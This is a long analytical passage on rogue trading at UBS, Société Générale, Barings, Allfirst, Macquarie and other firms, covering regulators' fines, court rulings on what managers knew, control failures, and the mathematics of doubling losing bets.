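- UBS needed plans to improve its end-of-day process or the accuracy of supervisory alerts
- supervisors had no effective procedure for delegating their duties when they were away
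- supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed
- compliance staff did not monitor how supervisors used the portal to deal with irregular alerts

The third point closely matches what went wrong after the desk moved in April 2011. But internal audit rated all four issues as medium risk, so it did not report them to the board's risk and audit committees. It closed all four, and the medium rating meant it could do so by looking at evidence of a remedy, without testing whether the remedy worked.

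In July 2011 the auditors found a "significant" problem with the portal. The equities and operations divisions needed to agree who would check that the portal was receiving complete data and that its filters for late, canceled and amended trades worked. The auditors demanded action from senior leaders by 31 December. Adoboli's trading came to light more than three months before that deadline.

The FSA had also seen the findings of the 2008 review and was satisfied with UBS's plans to fix the weaknesses. It had sent banks advice on rogue trading in 2008. US regulators had similarly accepted Daiwa's assurances, although the FSA did not accuse UBS of misleading it.

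UBS had another warning in August 2009, when the FSA fined it £8 million over unauthorized currency and precious metals trading in its London branch's wealth management business. Employees had made the trades through 39 customers' accounts in 2006 and 2007, and UBS paid the customers more than $42 million in compensation. Because the trades went through customers' accounts, this was not rogue trading in the strict sense, but some of the weaknesses were similar. Employees could wait up to 24 hours before giving the full details of a trade, and they could cancel it and rebook it to a different customer. The front office could enter, change and approve trades without effective challenge from the back office.

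UBS reported its investigation of the wealth management case to the FSA on 30 January 2008, six days after Société Générale announced Kerviel's loss. UBS therefore had a recent example of its own when it began the 2008 review. The FSA acknowledged that the two UBS cases differed but held that the bank should have considered whether other parts of the London branch had the same problems.

### The British fine and the Swiss restrictions

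The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, based on the revenue of the division that included Adoboli's desk. It took the division's revenue for the 12 months before September 2011 and left out the unauthorized trading loss, which would otherwise have made the figure negative. It rated the breach at level 4 for seriousness, for which the penalty is 15% of revenue. That came to £42.4 million, so the division's revenue must have been about £283 million. UBS then received a 30% discount for settling early:

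£42.4 million × 0.70 = £29.7 million

The FSA treated the 2009 fine and the long concealment as aggravating factors. The mitigating factors were that no clients had lost money, UBS had reported the matter promptly, and it had spent about £16 million on the independent investigation. UBS had also recovered or withheld more than £34 million of pay from employees involved, which was more than the new fine. The FSA decided that the aggravating and mitigating factors balanced out and left the amount unchanged.

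The FSA said in a press statement that the penalty should make clear that it expected much higher standards. It is doubtful that the fine added much as a deterrent, because it was only about 2% of what UBS had already lost, based on the currency conversions in Swissinfo's *Financial watchdogs find failings at UBS*. The amount depended on the division's revenue, so it would have been the same if Adoboli had lost half or twice as much.

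Swiss authorities had no power to fine the bank, according to The Global Legal Post, which cited the Financial Times. FINMA instead restricted what the investment bank could do. It had imposed these restrictions soon after the loss became known:

- The investment bank could not make acquisitions.
- It needed FINMA's approval for new business likely to make its operations more complex.
- FINMA capped its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily, and lowered the cap in stages from 2012 to 2015.
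- The London branch had its own cap, which also fell over time.

These measures probably affected UBS more than the fine did, because they limited the investment bank's growth while it repaired its controls. FINMA also appointed an independent investigator to oversee the repairs. Once UBS had finished them, an audit firm would examine whether the new controls worked.

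## What the trials and the traders' own accounts add

Adoboli told the jury that senior managers knew what he was doing and encouraged him to take risks, according to the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss*. Kerviel made a similar claim about Société Générale, which denies it. If the traders are right, the banks accepted the risk-taking while it made money and called it fraud after it led to losses. The opposing view is that the traders were skilled liars who deceived honest colleagues.

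People disagree about what managers knew partly because they use "knew" loosely. The word can mean that a manager knew about the hidden positions, only let the trader break smaller rules, or saw a warning sign and never asked about it. Evidence of one of these doesn't show the others.

| Trader | Criminal outcome | Prison sentence | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson | Pleaded guilty in Singapore, 1995 | Six and a half years, of which he served about three and a half | |
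| Iguchi | Pleaded guilty to fraud and embezzlement in New York, 1995 | Four years | |
| Kerviel | Guilty of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system, 2010; upheld in 2012 and 2014 | Five years, two of them suspended | Permanent ban from financial markets work; damages of €4.9 billion, later cut to €1 million |
| Adoboli | Guilty of two counts of fraud and cleared of four of false accounting, 2012 | Seven years | Ban from regulated finance, 2015 |

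These outcomes settle the traders' guilt but not the banks'. Société Générale, for example, took part in Kerviel's trials as a victim claiming damages. The traders have an interest in spreading the blame to the banks, which want to avoid it. Société Générale's *Les 10 points clés pour comprendre l'affaire Jérôme Kerviel* (2016) credits its control systems with alerting it on 18 January 2008, eleven days after the bank's daily report had first flagged the false forwards.

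The trials produced evidence that the bank's inspectors lacked. The criminal court that first tried Kerviel heard testimony from Alain Declerck, who had been his manager in 2005 and 2006 and whom the inspectors had been unable to question (Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, 2010). When Kerviel appealed, several other managers testified under oath (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012).

### The case that Kerviel's managers knew

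Kerviel's best evidence is that his managers admitted tolerating bets on the market's direction that he closed by evening. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, quoted their testimony at length in its ruling. Declerck, one of the managers, said Kerviel could take such bets of up to €1 million during the day. In 2005, Declerck and another manager reprimanded Kerviel over his Allianz shares and warned that the bank might fire him if he did it again. A month later, the bank raised his daytime limit to €5 million.

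Another trader on the desk had seen Kerviel take positions of up to €50 million with management's knowledge. That was ten times the limit Declerck described, although the appeal court thought the limit had risen as the desk grew in 2007. Eric Cordelle, who managed the desk from April 2007, had watched Kerviel make such trades on a colleague's terminal.

Kerviel also argued that anyone could find his real positions in the front-office system "in three clicks". He could point to an email of 16 April 2007 in which Marine Auclair, who worked on the monthly comparison of front-office and accounting results, told two of Kerviel's superiors that some of his futures and forwards were fictitious. In January 2008 Cordelle noticed a cash surplus of €1.4 billion and asked Kerviel to lend it out, but didn't ask where it had come from. Kerviel said he took this to mean that Cordelle knew it was trading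 profit.

While Société Générale was selling Kerviel's position from 21 to 23 January 2008, a small team at the bank entered fictitious trades each evening so that other employees wouldn't notice the sales. Kerviel's lawyers claimed this showed that entering fictitious trades was normal at the bank.

### The case that he deceived them

The appeal court rejected all of this in 2012, and its answers are mostly convincing. It accepted that managers tolerated trades within the day, but only up to about 500 contracts. Kerviel said he hadn't hidden positions of 400 or 500 futures from his superiors. He had told nobody about some twenty larger ones, which reached 6,000 or 7,000.

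Auclair used "fictitious" in her email to mean a technical correction, though the word looks damning out of context. Kerviel had told control staff that the system couldn't value certain warrants properly if they hit their barrier at the end of a month, and that he had entered the trades to correct for this. He altered the warrants' details in the system and supplied forged emails to support the story, and Auclair believed him. She testified that she had thought him careless but never imagined that anything lay behind the discrepancies.

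The "three clicks" argument has a similar weakness. Kerviel's area had about 100,000 futures transactions in 2007, and a manager from the bank's IT department said staff could find anything in the system if they knew what they were looking for. Cordelle had had two hours of training on the system and admitted he didn't know how to use it to check trades. This is good evidence both that he didn't know about the positions and that the bank had put someone in charge of the desk who couldn't check its work.

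The court treated the bank's own false trades as an exceptional measure to keep the sale secret. The bank also made them after it had discovered the fraud, so they provide little evidence of what managers had accepted before.

The most damaging evidence against Kerviel was what he said and wrote himself. He told investigators that if he hadn't hidden his position, the bank would probably have made him close it. In November 2007, when Eurex was asking about his trades, he wrote to a friend that he was "in the shit". In December the friend suggested a holiday, and Kerviel replied that he would take it in jail. He wrote these messages before he had a defense to prepare, and they don't sound like messages from someone whose bosses had approved the trades.

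His defense also changed. According to the appeal court, he first acknowledged that the bank knew nothing, then suggested that it must have known, and later claimed that his managers knew and let him continue because he was making money. When investigators pointed out that he had lost €2.5 billion by June 2007, he replied that his managers would have lost their jobs if anyone had found out. This explanation is conceivable, since managers do sometimes hide bad news, as Daiwa's did, but it would mean that his managers risked a position of €30 billion, about as much as the bank's entire capital.

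At his appeal, Kerviel went further and alleged that the bank had been setting him up since 2006 to disguise its losses on American subprime mortgages. The court noted that this plan could only have worked if he lost money, and he had just made a large profit in 2007. His main witness worked at the brokerage Fimat and had noticed an account whose trades mirrored Kerviel's in late January 2008. The account belonged to the employee who was selling Kerviel's position for the bank, which the witness admitted he hadn't known.

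The evidence supports the court's conclusion that Kerviel's superiors didn't know about the overnight positions. It also shows that they tolerated unauthorized intraday trading and failed to ask obvious questions. Jean-Pierre Mustier, seven levels above Kerviel, testified at the first trial that if anyone had tolerated those intraday trades, it was a mistake.

### Who should pay for the loss

In 2010 and 2012 the courts ordered Kerviel to repay the entire €4.9 billion. He argued that the bank had caused much of the loss by selling his positions in a hurry, because a week before the sale they had been losing only €2.7 billion. The appeal court held that the bank had no choice. It cited an analysis estimating that keeping the position could have cost an average of €8 billion between 21 January and 8 October 2008, and more than €18 billion that October.

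In March 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld Kerviel's conviction but overturned the damages. The appeal court had found that more than a year of poor supervision helped make the fraud possible. It had still refused to reduce the damages, because French courts didn't reduce them for a victim's carelessness when the offense was intentional and against property. The Cour de cassation abandoned this rule, allowing judges to divide the loss according to each side's faults. Le Club des juristes (2016) called the change one of the most remarkable reversals in French criminal case law for decades.

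The case went to the Versailles appeal court, where the state's advocate general argued that Société Générale deserved no damages. But according to the bank's *Kerviel case* (2016), he also rejected the claim that the bank had known about the trading. On 23 September 2016 the court ordered Kerviel to pay €1 million, about 0.02% of the loss.

Despite that tiny share, the judges did not think the bank was complicit. Dufour (2016) reports in *Affaire Kerviel* that Kerviel couldn't explain to them why the bank would have wanted such dangerous positions, why it would have chosen him to take them, or why he had worked so hard to hide them. But the judges severely criticized the bank's supervision. In passages that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted, they blamed "managerial choices" that favored risk-taking for the sake of profit, and said the bank's faults had played a "major and decisive role" in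 the loss.

The Versailles ruling is the strongest judicial support for the view that Société Générale accepted lax discipline because it was profitable, even though the same judges rejected Kerviel's claim that the bank was complicit. Even if the bank's faults were the main cause, it isn't obvious why Kerviel's share of the loss should be 0.02% rather than, say, 10%. Dufour thought the outcome suited the case but raised questions of legal principle.

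### Kerviel's dismissal

The employment case dealt more directly with when the bank learned of Kerviel's misconduct. French employers normally have two months from learning of misconduct to begin disciplinary action. Société Générale began on 25 January 2008, so it met the deadline only if it hadn't known before late November 2007. On 7 June 2016 a labor tribunal ruled that the bank had acted too late, which implied it had known earlier. The tribunal awarded Kerviel €100,000 for unfair dismissal and €20,000 for the humiliating way the bank dismissed him, among other sums.

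The Cour d'appel de Paris (2018) reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation (2021) rejected Kerviel's final appeal. Both courts relied on the criminal judgment. Under French law, a trader doesn't commit a breach of trust if the bank knows how he is using its money, so Kerviel's conviction required a finding that the bank didn't know, and that finding bound the labor courts. Because neither court weighed the evidence about managers' knowledge afresh, their rulings made the outcome final but don't independently support the 2012 finding.

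The bank had dismissed Kerviel for the most serious category of misconduct, which requires an intention to harm the employer. The 2018 court found that he had acted for his own benefit and lowered the misconduct to the next category down, but he still lost his severance pay.

### The tax refund

Société Générale had another reason to insist that it hadn't known. It deducted the loss from its taxable profits and received about €2.2 billion back from the state, according to Orange's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair*. The refund included €1.69 billion set against earlier years' taxes, though the bank told the Paris appeal court that this part was €1.147 billion. Under French case law, the bank could lose the deduction if its managers had caused the loss deliberately or through an obvious failure to organize controls.

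Orange, a journalist at the French news site Mediapart, also described an internal paper that Cédric Bourgeois wrote for prosecutors in May 2008. Bourgeois thought it "barely plausible" that Cordelle was unaware of Kerviel's actions, given the number of alerts in 2007. He cited Eurex's head of surveillance, who had told investigators that the bank must have known about the positions because it paid the margin on them. He also observed that the bank would benefit from showing that a complex fraud had defeated its controls. Prosecutors did not pursue his suggestions. Société Générale dismissed the paper as a "supposed document" that had mysteriously appeared eight years later.

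The paper deserves some weight because its author worked for the prosecution, not for Kerviel. But the margin payments are weaker evidence than Eurex's official supposed, since the back office paid one combined sum for many traders. At least one of the paper's figures also looks wrong. According to Orange, it lists Kerviel as buying 150,000 DAX contracts on 19 October 2007. At about €200,000 each, they would have been worth €30 billion. That equals his entire hidden position at the end of that month, which the bank's inspectors recorded as short. The refund gave the bank a strong motive to deny knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the bank knew.

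The government defended the deduction in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, arguing that nobody had shown that directors knowingly allowed the trades. The Versailles ruling made this position harder to defend. In *Question écrite n° 102765*, addressed to the budget minister, the deputy Premat interpreted the ruling as holding the bank responsible for most of the loss. On the day of the judgment, two ministers asked the tax authorities to examine its implications for the bank, according to the Ministère de l'Economie et des Finances' *Michel Sapin et Christian Eckert demandent à l'Administration fiscale d'examiner le dossier* (2016).

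### Adoboli's split verdict

Adoboli didn't dispute what he had done. In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (2012), the judge said the jury had to decide why he did it, whether it was an abuse of his position, and whether he realized that sensible and honest people would consider it dishonest. The claim that managers knew mattered mainly to the last question, because a trader who believes his bosses approve of his methods may not think he is being dishonest.

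The jury convicted him of two counts of fraud by abuse of position. One covered an earlier period, when his trading caused no provable loss. The other covered a later period, when he lost $2.25 billion and at one point exposed the bank to a possible loss of $11.8 billion. The Herald reported that the jurors were unanimous on the later fraud and convicted him of the earlier one by a majority. Keith sentenced him to four years for the earlier fraud and seven for the later one, to run at the same time.

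The same jury cleared him of four counts of false accounting, although nobody disputed that he had entered false trades. His solicitors, Bark & Co (2012), noted that the two sets of charges came under different laws, the Fraud Act 2006 and the Theft Act 1968. For the fraud counts, it was enough that he had dishonestly abused his position and knew that he was exposing UBS to the risk of huge losses. He didn't need to have wanted the bank to lose money, and Keith accepted that he hadn't. On the false accounting counts, Keith suspected that the jurors weren't sure that Adoboli had entered the trades mainly for his own financial gain. English juries don't give reasons, so this is an informed guess. If he was right, the jury may still have thought the false entries were dishonest, and the acquittals don't show whether managers knew of them.

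Keith accepted parts of Adoboli's story. He agreed that Adoboli began breaking his limits mainly to increase the bank's profits, and only secondarily for his bonus and promotion. He also didn't doubt that Adoboli had been persuaded to bet on a rising market when Adoboli expected it to fall. This fits the claim that people at UBS encouraged him to take risks, and so does the fact that his supervisor congratulated him on a profit from a position well over his limit. But encouraging him to bet on a rise doesn't mean they knew his hedges were false.

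The verdict doesn't rule out that others knew about Adoboli's methods, because the jury could have believed that some colleagues did and still have concluded that he knew he was being dishonest. His fellow trader John Hughes knew about the secret reserve of profits but believed that none of their managers did. This makes it more likely that other traders on the desk knew some of Adoboli's secrets than that UBS's management approved of them.

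### Leeson, Iguchi and their superiors

Leeson pleaded guilty, so no criminal trial tested what Barings' managers knew. He later blamed their ignorance more than any complicity. In *Nick Leeson* (2016), a Chartered Management Institute article, he says he first hid a loss to protect a junior colleague who had made a mistake a few days into her job. He told a senior colleague, who said to refer it to London, but Leeson never did. Other staff in Singapore, whom he describes as naïve rather than complicit, then grew used to putting their mistakes in the same account.

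Leeson says his managers accepted "completely ridiculous stories" because they didn't understand the business well enough to challenge him. This account is convenient for him, since by 2016 he was selling advice on risk management. But claiming that his bosses knew would have helped him more, and he doesn't claim it. His account also matches the British inquiry's finding of incompetence, so he is more believable on this point than on his own motives. His story about protecting a colleague explains, at most, the first hidden loss.

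The strongest claim of a cover-up at Barings came from Ron Baker, another executive. Rodgers (1996), in *Baker launches attack on Barings bosses*, reports that Baker told a committee of MPs that Simon Jones and James Bax had covered up Leeson's forging of Baker's name. Leeson had used the forgery to get the auditors to accept his false year-end entry. Baker pointed out that Barings' managers called the transaction an operational error, even though the auditors had cleared it because he had supposedly approved it. He argued that a genuine error could not have been approved at the time.

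This inconsistency supports the Singapore inspectors' view that managers tried to bury the matter. But Baker was defending himself. He had taken formal responsibility for Leeson's business on 1 January 1995, and a judge later disqualified him as a director for incompetence. His evidence also concerns one suspicious transaction in the bank's last weeks, and doesn't show that Jones or Bax knew about the positions in account 88888.

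Daiwa is the clearest case of managers knowing. The bank's guilty plea supports Iguchi's claim that his superiors wanted the loss hidden, but only for the weeks after he confessed. His letter suggests that the president hadn't known earlier, because Iguchi would hardly have needed to confess to a man who already knew. The letter doesn't show how the branch's managers would have reacted if they had found the trades themselves, and Daiwa's handling of its trust company's losses gives little reason to expect that they would have reacted well.

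## What other cases and loss records show

The cases at Barings, Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS became famous because the losses were enormous, so they may not be typical of rogue trading. The four cases below are less well known. One happened at a company that wasn't a bank, and another involved several traders acting together.

| Firm and trader | Product | Period of hidden trading | Reported loss | How it came to light |
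|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo, Yasuo Hamanaka | Copper | About 1987 to 1996 | $2.6 billion | The company said it found evidence in June 1996, a month after moving him to another job |
| Allfirst, John Rusnak | Currencies | About 1997 to 2002 | $691 million | Telephone calls to supposed counterparties |
| National Australia Bank, Luke Duffy and three others | Currency options | Late 2003 to January 2004 | A$360 million | Junior staff alerted managers |
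| Macquarie, Travis Klein | Commodity futures | June 2020 to February 2022 | $57.8 million | A routine report showed a breached limit |

### Copper at Sumitomo

Hamanaka ran the copper team at Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), settled a case against the company for $150 million in May 1998 (CFTC, 1998). The CFTC's order, *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, traces the trouble to around 1987, when Hamanaka became head of the team. The team was losing money on its purchases and sales of copper, and he and a colleague speculated in futures to win it back but lost more. He recorded these trades in private notebooks instead of the company's books.

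From late 1993, Hamanaka worked with a new copper merchant in New York. Under their supply contracts, Sumitomo paid the higher of the market price and an agreed minimum, and the merchant gave back 30% of any amount above the minimum. Both firms therefore gained when copper prices rose. The contracts also gave Hamanaka a reason to hold large positions, although Sumitomo immediately resold half of the copper due in 1995 and 1996 to the merchant's supplier. He forged his superiors' signatures so that the merchant could trade in Sumitomo's name.

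By late 1995 the two firms at times controlled all the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses. Anyone who had promised to deliver copper there had to buy it from them or pay to postpone delivery, which pushed up the price. After Sumitomo dismissed Hamanaka, copper fell from highs of about $2,800 a ton to less than $2,000. His trading harmed copper users around the world, while the losses in the four famous cases fell mainly on the banks.

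It isn't certain that Hamanaka's trading at Sumitomo was rogue trading. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Sumitomo said it first found evidence of unauthorized trading on 5 June 1996. The CFTC made no finding about whether Hamanaka's superiors knew, because the company was liable for manipulating the market either way. A Japanese court sentenced him to eight years in prison and criticized Sumitomo for trusting him too much and monitoring him too little. The court's criticism fits negligence better than complicity, but Sumitomo was facing private lawsuits and had good reason to call the trades unauthorized.

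### False options at Allfirst

Allfirst was a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). The main account of its loss is Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), often called the Ludwig report after the consulting firm's head, Eugene Ludwig. Promontory and a law firm wrote it in 30 days for the banks' boards. They called it preliminary because Rusnak had refused to speak to them and they couldn't compel anyone else to.

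Like Leeson, Rusnak claimed to be doing arbitrage. He said he was exploiting price differences between currency options and other currency trades, but he was mostly betting on whether currencies would rise or fall. Around 1997 he lost heavily on the Japanese yen and began to create fake options.

Suppose he had lost $10 million. He would record selling one put option for $10 million and buying another, with the same strike, for the same price. Both trades were supposedly with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore, so no cash had to change hands. But the option he had "sold" expired that day, while the one he had "bought" lasted about a month. By the next morning the books showed only the purchased option, an asset worth $10 million that canceled the loss. Before it expired, he replaced it with a new pair.

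The trades made no sense, because an option that lasts a month should cost more than one that lasts a day, and nobody would let a put worth $10 million expire unused. Allfirst had no report listing options that expired on the day of the trade, so nobody looked at them. The back-office employee who should have confirmed the trades skipped them, apparently because they involved no net payment and he would have had to phone Asia at night.

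False options could hide a loss but couldn't pay for it. In 2001 Rusnak raised $300 million by selling five real options with very large premiums, which were really loans. He then entered false trades to make it look as if Allfirst had bought the options back. When the bank finally added up his losses, more than half of the total consisted of real debts missing from its books:

$291.6 million in false assets + $397.3 million in unrecorded debts + $2.3 million in other losses = $691.2 million

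Rusnak could also manipulate the bank's main measure of his risk, an estimate of how much he might lose on a very bad day. His limit on this measure was $1.55 million. The employee who calculated the estimate used a spreadsheet that took data from Rusnak's own computer, including trades he had supposedly made late in the day. AIB's staff later found such trades on 52 of the 58 days they sampled.

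The back office got its exchange rates through Rusnak's computer because Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. In July 2000 a risk analyst wrote that this was "a failed procedure", but Allfirst did not fix it until October 2001. Rusnak had already altered the rates, but nobody checked for this.

An internal audit in August 2000 came close to finding him. The auditors sampled 25 trades to see whether the back office had confirmed them, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. If auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of including at least one false option is roughly:

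1 − (½)ⁿ

That gives 50% for one option, 75% for two and 97% for five. The auditors would still have needed to contact the counterparties themselves, because Rusnak could forge confirmations. He kept the forgeries on his computer in a file called "fake docs".

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two options without confirmations and, by his account, told the employee to confirm them. On 30 January 2002 he discovered that they were still unconfirmed and ordered calls that night to the banks in Asia, which said they had no such trades. Société Générale also established that trades were fake by asking the supposed counterparty.

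### Four traders at National Australia Bank

The currency options desk at National Australia Bank (NAB) increased its exposure to the US dollar in late 2003 and lost heavily when the dollar fell. Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of PricewaterhouseCoopers' investigation, puts the false trades in the bank's system at A$185 million by 12 January 2004, about half of the final loss. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* reports that the traders had gone undetected for up to three months before junior staff alerted managers.

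Luke Duffy, David Bullen, Gianni Gray and Vince Ficarra took part. Australia's securities regulator alleged that Gray had helped another trader enter and cancel three false currency trades worth about A$117 million, according to *NAB 'rogue' currency options trader receives 16-month prison sentence*. Bullen influenced other dealers to process false trades, according to Money Management's *NAB rogue traders jailed*. FX Markets' *Ex-NAB traders jailed* reported that he received the longest sentence, 44 months.

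Traders who cooperate can support one another's explanations and false entries, which should make concealment easier. But each additional person can also make a mistake or confess. NAB's traders went undetected for about three months, while Rusnak, acting alone, went undetected for roughly five years. One case isn't enough to show that groups get caught sooner, since any group that was never caught would be missing from the record.

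Australia's banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), raised concerns about risk management with NAB's board in January 2003, before the losses, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). In a letter published by the Parliament of Australia, a NAB director, Mrs. Walter, argued that nobody could present PricewaterhouseCoopers' report from the bank's own investigation as independent. According to *NAB releases Apra report*, APRA's separate report reached many of the same conclusions, including that line managers had ignored warning signals. This agreement makes the findings about NAB's controls more believable, even if Walter was right about how the bank had handled its investigation.

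### Macquarie and the same old gaps

In November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Macquarie Bank's London branch £13 million after a relatively junior trader recorded 426 fictitious trades over 20 months to hide his losses. Macquarie had most of the checks Société Générale had lacked in 2008, but each had a gap he could use.

Product control had to investigate backdated trades only if they changed the trader's daily profit by more than $50,000. Staff told him about this threshold, and he entered offsetting trades to stay below it.

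Another team compared the bank's futures with the exchange's records every evening. But Macquarie had excluded trades with a future clearing date from this check, so Klein kept postponing the date.

Each change should have appeared in a report on canceled, amended and backdated trades. Between June 2020 and December 2021, Klein accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 entries for his desk, or 70%. His supervisors received a weekly summary, which left out exchange-traded futures until May 2021. After that, the system automatically marked them as explained, on the assumption that the evening comparison would catch any problem, but that comparison excluded Klein's trades.

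He also sent 46 falsified price quotes to the team that valued his positions. These were 63% of all the quotes he supplied, and the team did not always check them with brokers.

In July 2020, within about six weeks of the first false trade, operations staff found several of his trades with no matching exchange record. They discussed the problem with a supervisor, but nobody followed it through. Between December 2019 and February 2020, before the false trades began, outside reviewers and internal auditors had also reported weaknesses in the bank's controls. Macquarie started a project to fix them but gave it too few people and no clear plan. The FCA thought that the bank would probably have caught him much earlier if it had completed the work.

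The FCA doubled the fine because it considered the original amount too small to deter banks. The final penalty was more than a quarter of the trading loss, whereas UBS's was about 2% of its loss. Klein received a ban but paid no fine. CMS's *FCA* (2024), a law firm's summary, says the regulator would have fined him £72,000 but accepted that this would cause him serious financial hardship.

### Smaller losses and loss databases

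Some traders have used similar methods to hide much smaller losses. Jeremy Nambiar made more than 100 fictitious entries at the Australian bank Westpac, some of them to hide a currency loss of just over $1 million, according to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Bans Jeremy Kaviraj Nambiar for 8 Years for False AUD/USD Trades*. Andrew Donaldson, a former Deutsche Bank trader in Sydney, received a suspended prison sentence for falsifying the bank's records, according to *Former Sydney FX trader sentenced for falsifying trading entries* (2019) from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

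The public knows about these traders because a regulator acted against them and published the result. A bank that finds a $1 million loss and dismisses the trader has little reason to announce it, so the known cases probably make the average rogue trading loss look larger than it is.

Loss databases collect many incidents in one place, but they can't easily show how common rogue trading is. *Losses and lawsuits*, a regular review of losses recorded in a commercial database, files Allfirst under "unauthorised trading". Other cases are harder to classify. Sumitomo's loss could count as market manipulation, and Iguchi's as theft. International banking rules group unauthorized trading with employee theft under internal fraud, so a total for internal fraud doesn't separate out the losses from rogue trading.

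A count of losses also can't show how common rogue trading is without the number of traders. Ten cases in a decade would be a rate 100 times higher among 1,000 traders than among 100,000. A database of losses leaves out traders who broke the rules, made money and stopped.

### Why the known cases can mislead

Hidden losses are easier to discover than hidden gains. A trader who is losing needs more and more cash and has to keep replacing false entries, while one who wins the money back can delete the entries and stop. Rusnak briefly recovered some of his losses in late 1999 and reduced his false options. If he had recovered everything, he could have let the remaining ones expire, and Allfirst might never have found out. The known cases therefore don't show that rogue traders nearly always lose.

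The evidence also leaves out banks that had the same weaknesses but no scandal. Macquarie's faulty controls applied to its whole metals and bulk commodities desk, but the FCA described only one trader who exploited them. Promontory thought the risk reports senior managers received at Allfirst and AIB were not unusual for banks of their kind. The High Court had made a similar point about Leeson's two roles at Barings.

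At all seven banks, including the four famous ones, auditors, inspectors or regulators had criticized controls or risk management before the rogue trading came to light. Such criticism is weak evidence that a bank has a rogue trader, because auditors look for weaknesses and usually find some. In the invented figures below, auditors have criticized 900 of 1,000 trading desks.

| | Criticized desks | Other desks |
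|---|---|---|
| Rogue trading that became public | 7 | 0 |
| Rogue trading that stayed secret | 11 | 2 |
| No rogue trading | 882 | 98 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The secret cases include traders who made money and stopped, and traders whose banks caught them early and dismissed them quietly. In total, 18 of the 900 criticized desks (2%) had a rogue trader, as did 2 of the 100 other desks (also 2%). Auditors' criticism of a desk therefore doesn't help predict rogue trading, even though auditors had criticized every desk in the public cases.

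This pattern could easily arise by chance. If each public case had a 90% chance of being on a criticized desk, the probability that all seven would be is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Auditors' criticism of a desk may well be a useful warning of rogue trading, but the proportion of desks they criticize is unknown. To test whether criticism is a useful warning, researchers would need to know how often auditors criticize desks that have no rogue trader, and inquiries into scandals don't collect that information.

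The same problem affects other features that the cases share, such as high reported profits, an aggressive trader or back-office staff who accept weak explanations. It matters less for findings about how traders avoided particular checks. Without studying any other bank, the FCA could establish that Klein's trades escaped the evening comparison because of their dates. But it would need data from other banks to estimate how often someone exploits a gap like that.

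Banks could collect better evidence by choosing trades at random from every desk, including those nobody suspects, and confirming each one directly with the other party to the trade. The results would include false trades that were still making money. They would also show how many desks had weak controls but no false trades in the sample.

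## Why hidden losses grow: models and experiments

Leeson's total loss roughly quadrupled in his last two months at Barings. Losses grow this way when a trader keeps raising the stakes to win back earlier losses. The mathematics is simple, but understanding why anyone would gamble this way with an employer's money requires looking at how banks reward and punish traders and how people behave after winning or losing.

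### Doubling the stake

Suppose a trader bets £1 million on a fair coin toss. He doubles his bet after each loss and stops when he wins or has lost ten bets in a row.

A win at any stage recovers all the earlier losses and leaves him £1 million ahead. After three losses, for example, he is down £7 million, and winning the next bet of £8 million puts him up £1 million. The tenth bet is £512 million. If he loses that one too, his total loss in millions of pounds is:

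1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

The chance of ten losses in a row is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so his expected gain is:

(1023/1024) × £1 million − (1/1024) × £1,023 million = 0

Doubling therefore doesn't improve the odds. It gives the trader a very high chance of a small gain and a very small chance of a disaster. Until the disaster comes, he looks brilliant. If he goes through the whole procedure once every trading day for a year of 250 days, the chance that he never loses ten bets in a row is:

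(1023/1024)²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

So he will probably finish the year with a profit of £250 million and no losing days. He would look extremely safe on a risk measure based on his past results, although his expected profit is still zero.

A limit on the size of each bet reduces the eventual loss. With a maximum of £8 million, the trader has to stop after four losses, when he is down £15 million. This happens once in 16 attempts, so the bank finds out early that he has no special skill. A trader who hides his bets escapes the limit and can keep doubling as long as the bank supplies the cash.

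A futures trader does the equivalent by doubling his position as the price falls. In the example below, a trader buys 1,000 Nikkei futures in Singapore, each worth ¥500 a point, when the index is at 20,000. He doubles his position every time the index falls by 1,000 points.

| Index | Contracts held after buying | Loss so far | Rise needed to break even | Rise needed if he had never bought more |
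|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | None | None | None |
| 19,000 | 2,000 | ¥0.5 billion | 500 points | 1,000 points |
| 18,000 | 4,000 | ¥1.5 billion | 750 points | 2,000 points |
| 17,000 | 8,000 | ¥3.5 billion | 875 points | 3,000 points |

However far the index falls, he never needs a rise of more than 1,000 points to get all his money back, so a recovery always seems close. But another fall of 1,000 points would now cost him ¥4 billion, more than he has lost so far.

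### Evidence that Leeson doubled

Leeson described himself as a doubler. *Doubling* (Brown and Steenbeek, 2001) quotes a passage from his memoir in which he wrote that he had doubled and redoubled his position in 1993, and that a rising market in July turned a £6 million loss into a profit. He was soon using account 88888 again, and "it became an addiction". According to Brown and Steenbeek, he recovered all his losses until October 1993. A run of successful recoveries followed by a failed one is what one would expect from the coin example.

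The two researchers tested Leeson's account in two ways. First, they compared his net position in Nikkei and Japanese government bond futures with his gains and losses from 26 January 1995 until he fled four weeks later. His position grew as his losses grew. He reduced it only modestly, and only when he had made a net gain since 26 January. The relationship was significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong.

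This test is useful because it uses Leeson's actual trades, but it covers only four weeks. A trader who had decided in advance to keep buying, and then lost money, would show much the same relationship. The sales after gains are harder to explain that way. "Doubling" also describes his trading only loosely. His holding of March Nikkei futures took almost four weeks to double, so he was adding heavily to a losing position without following the strict rule in the coin example.

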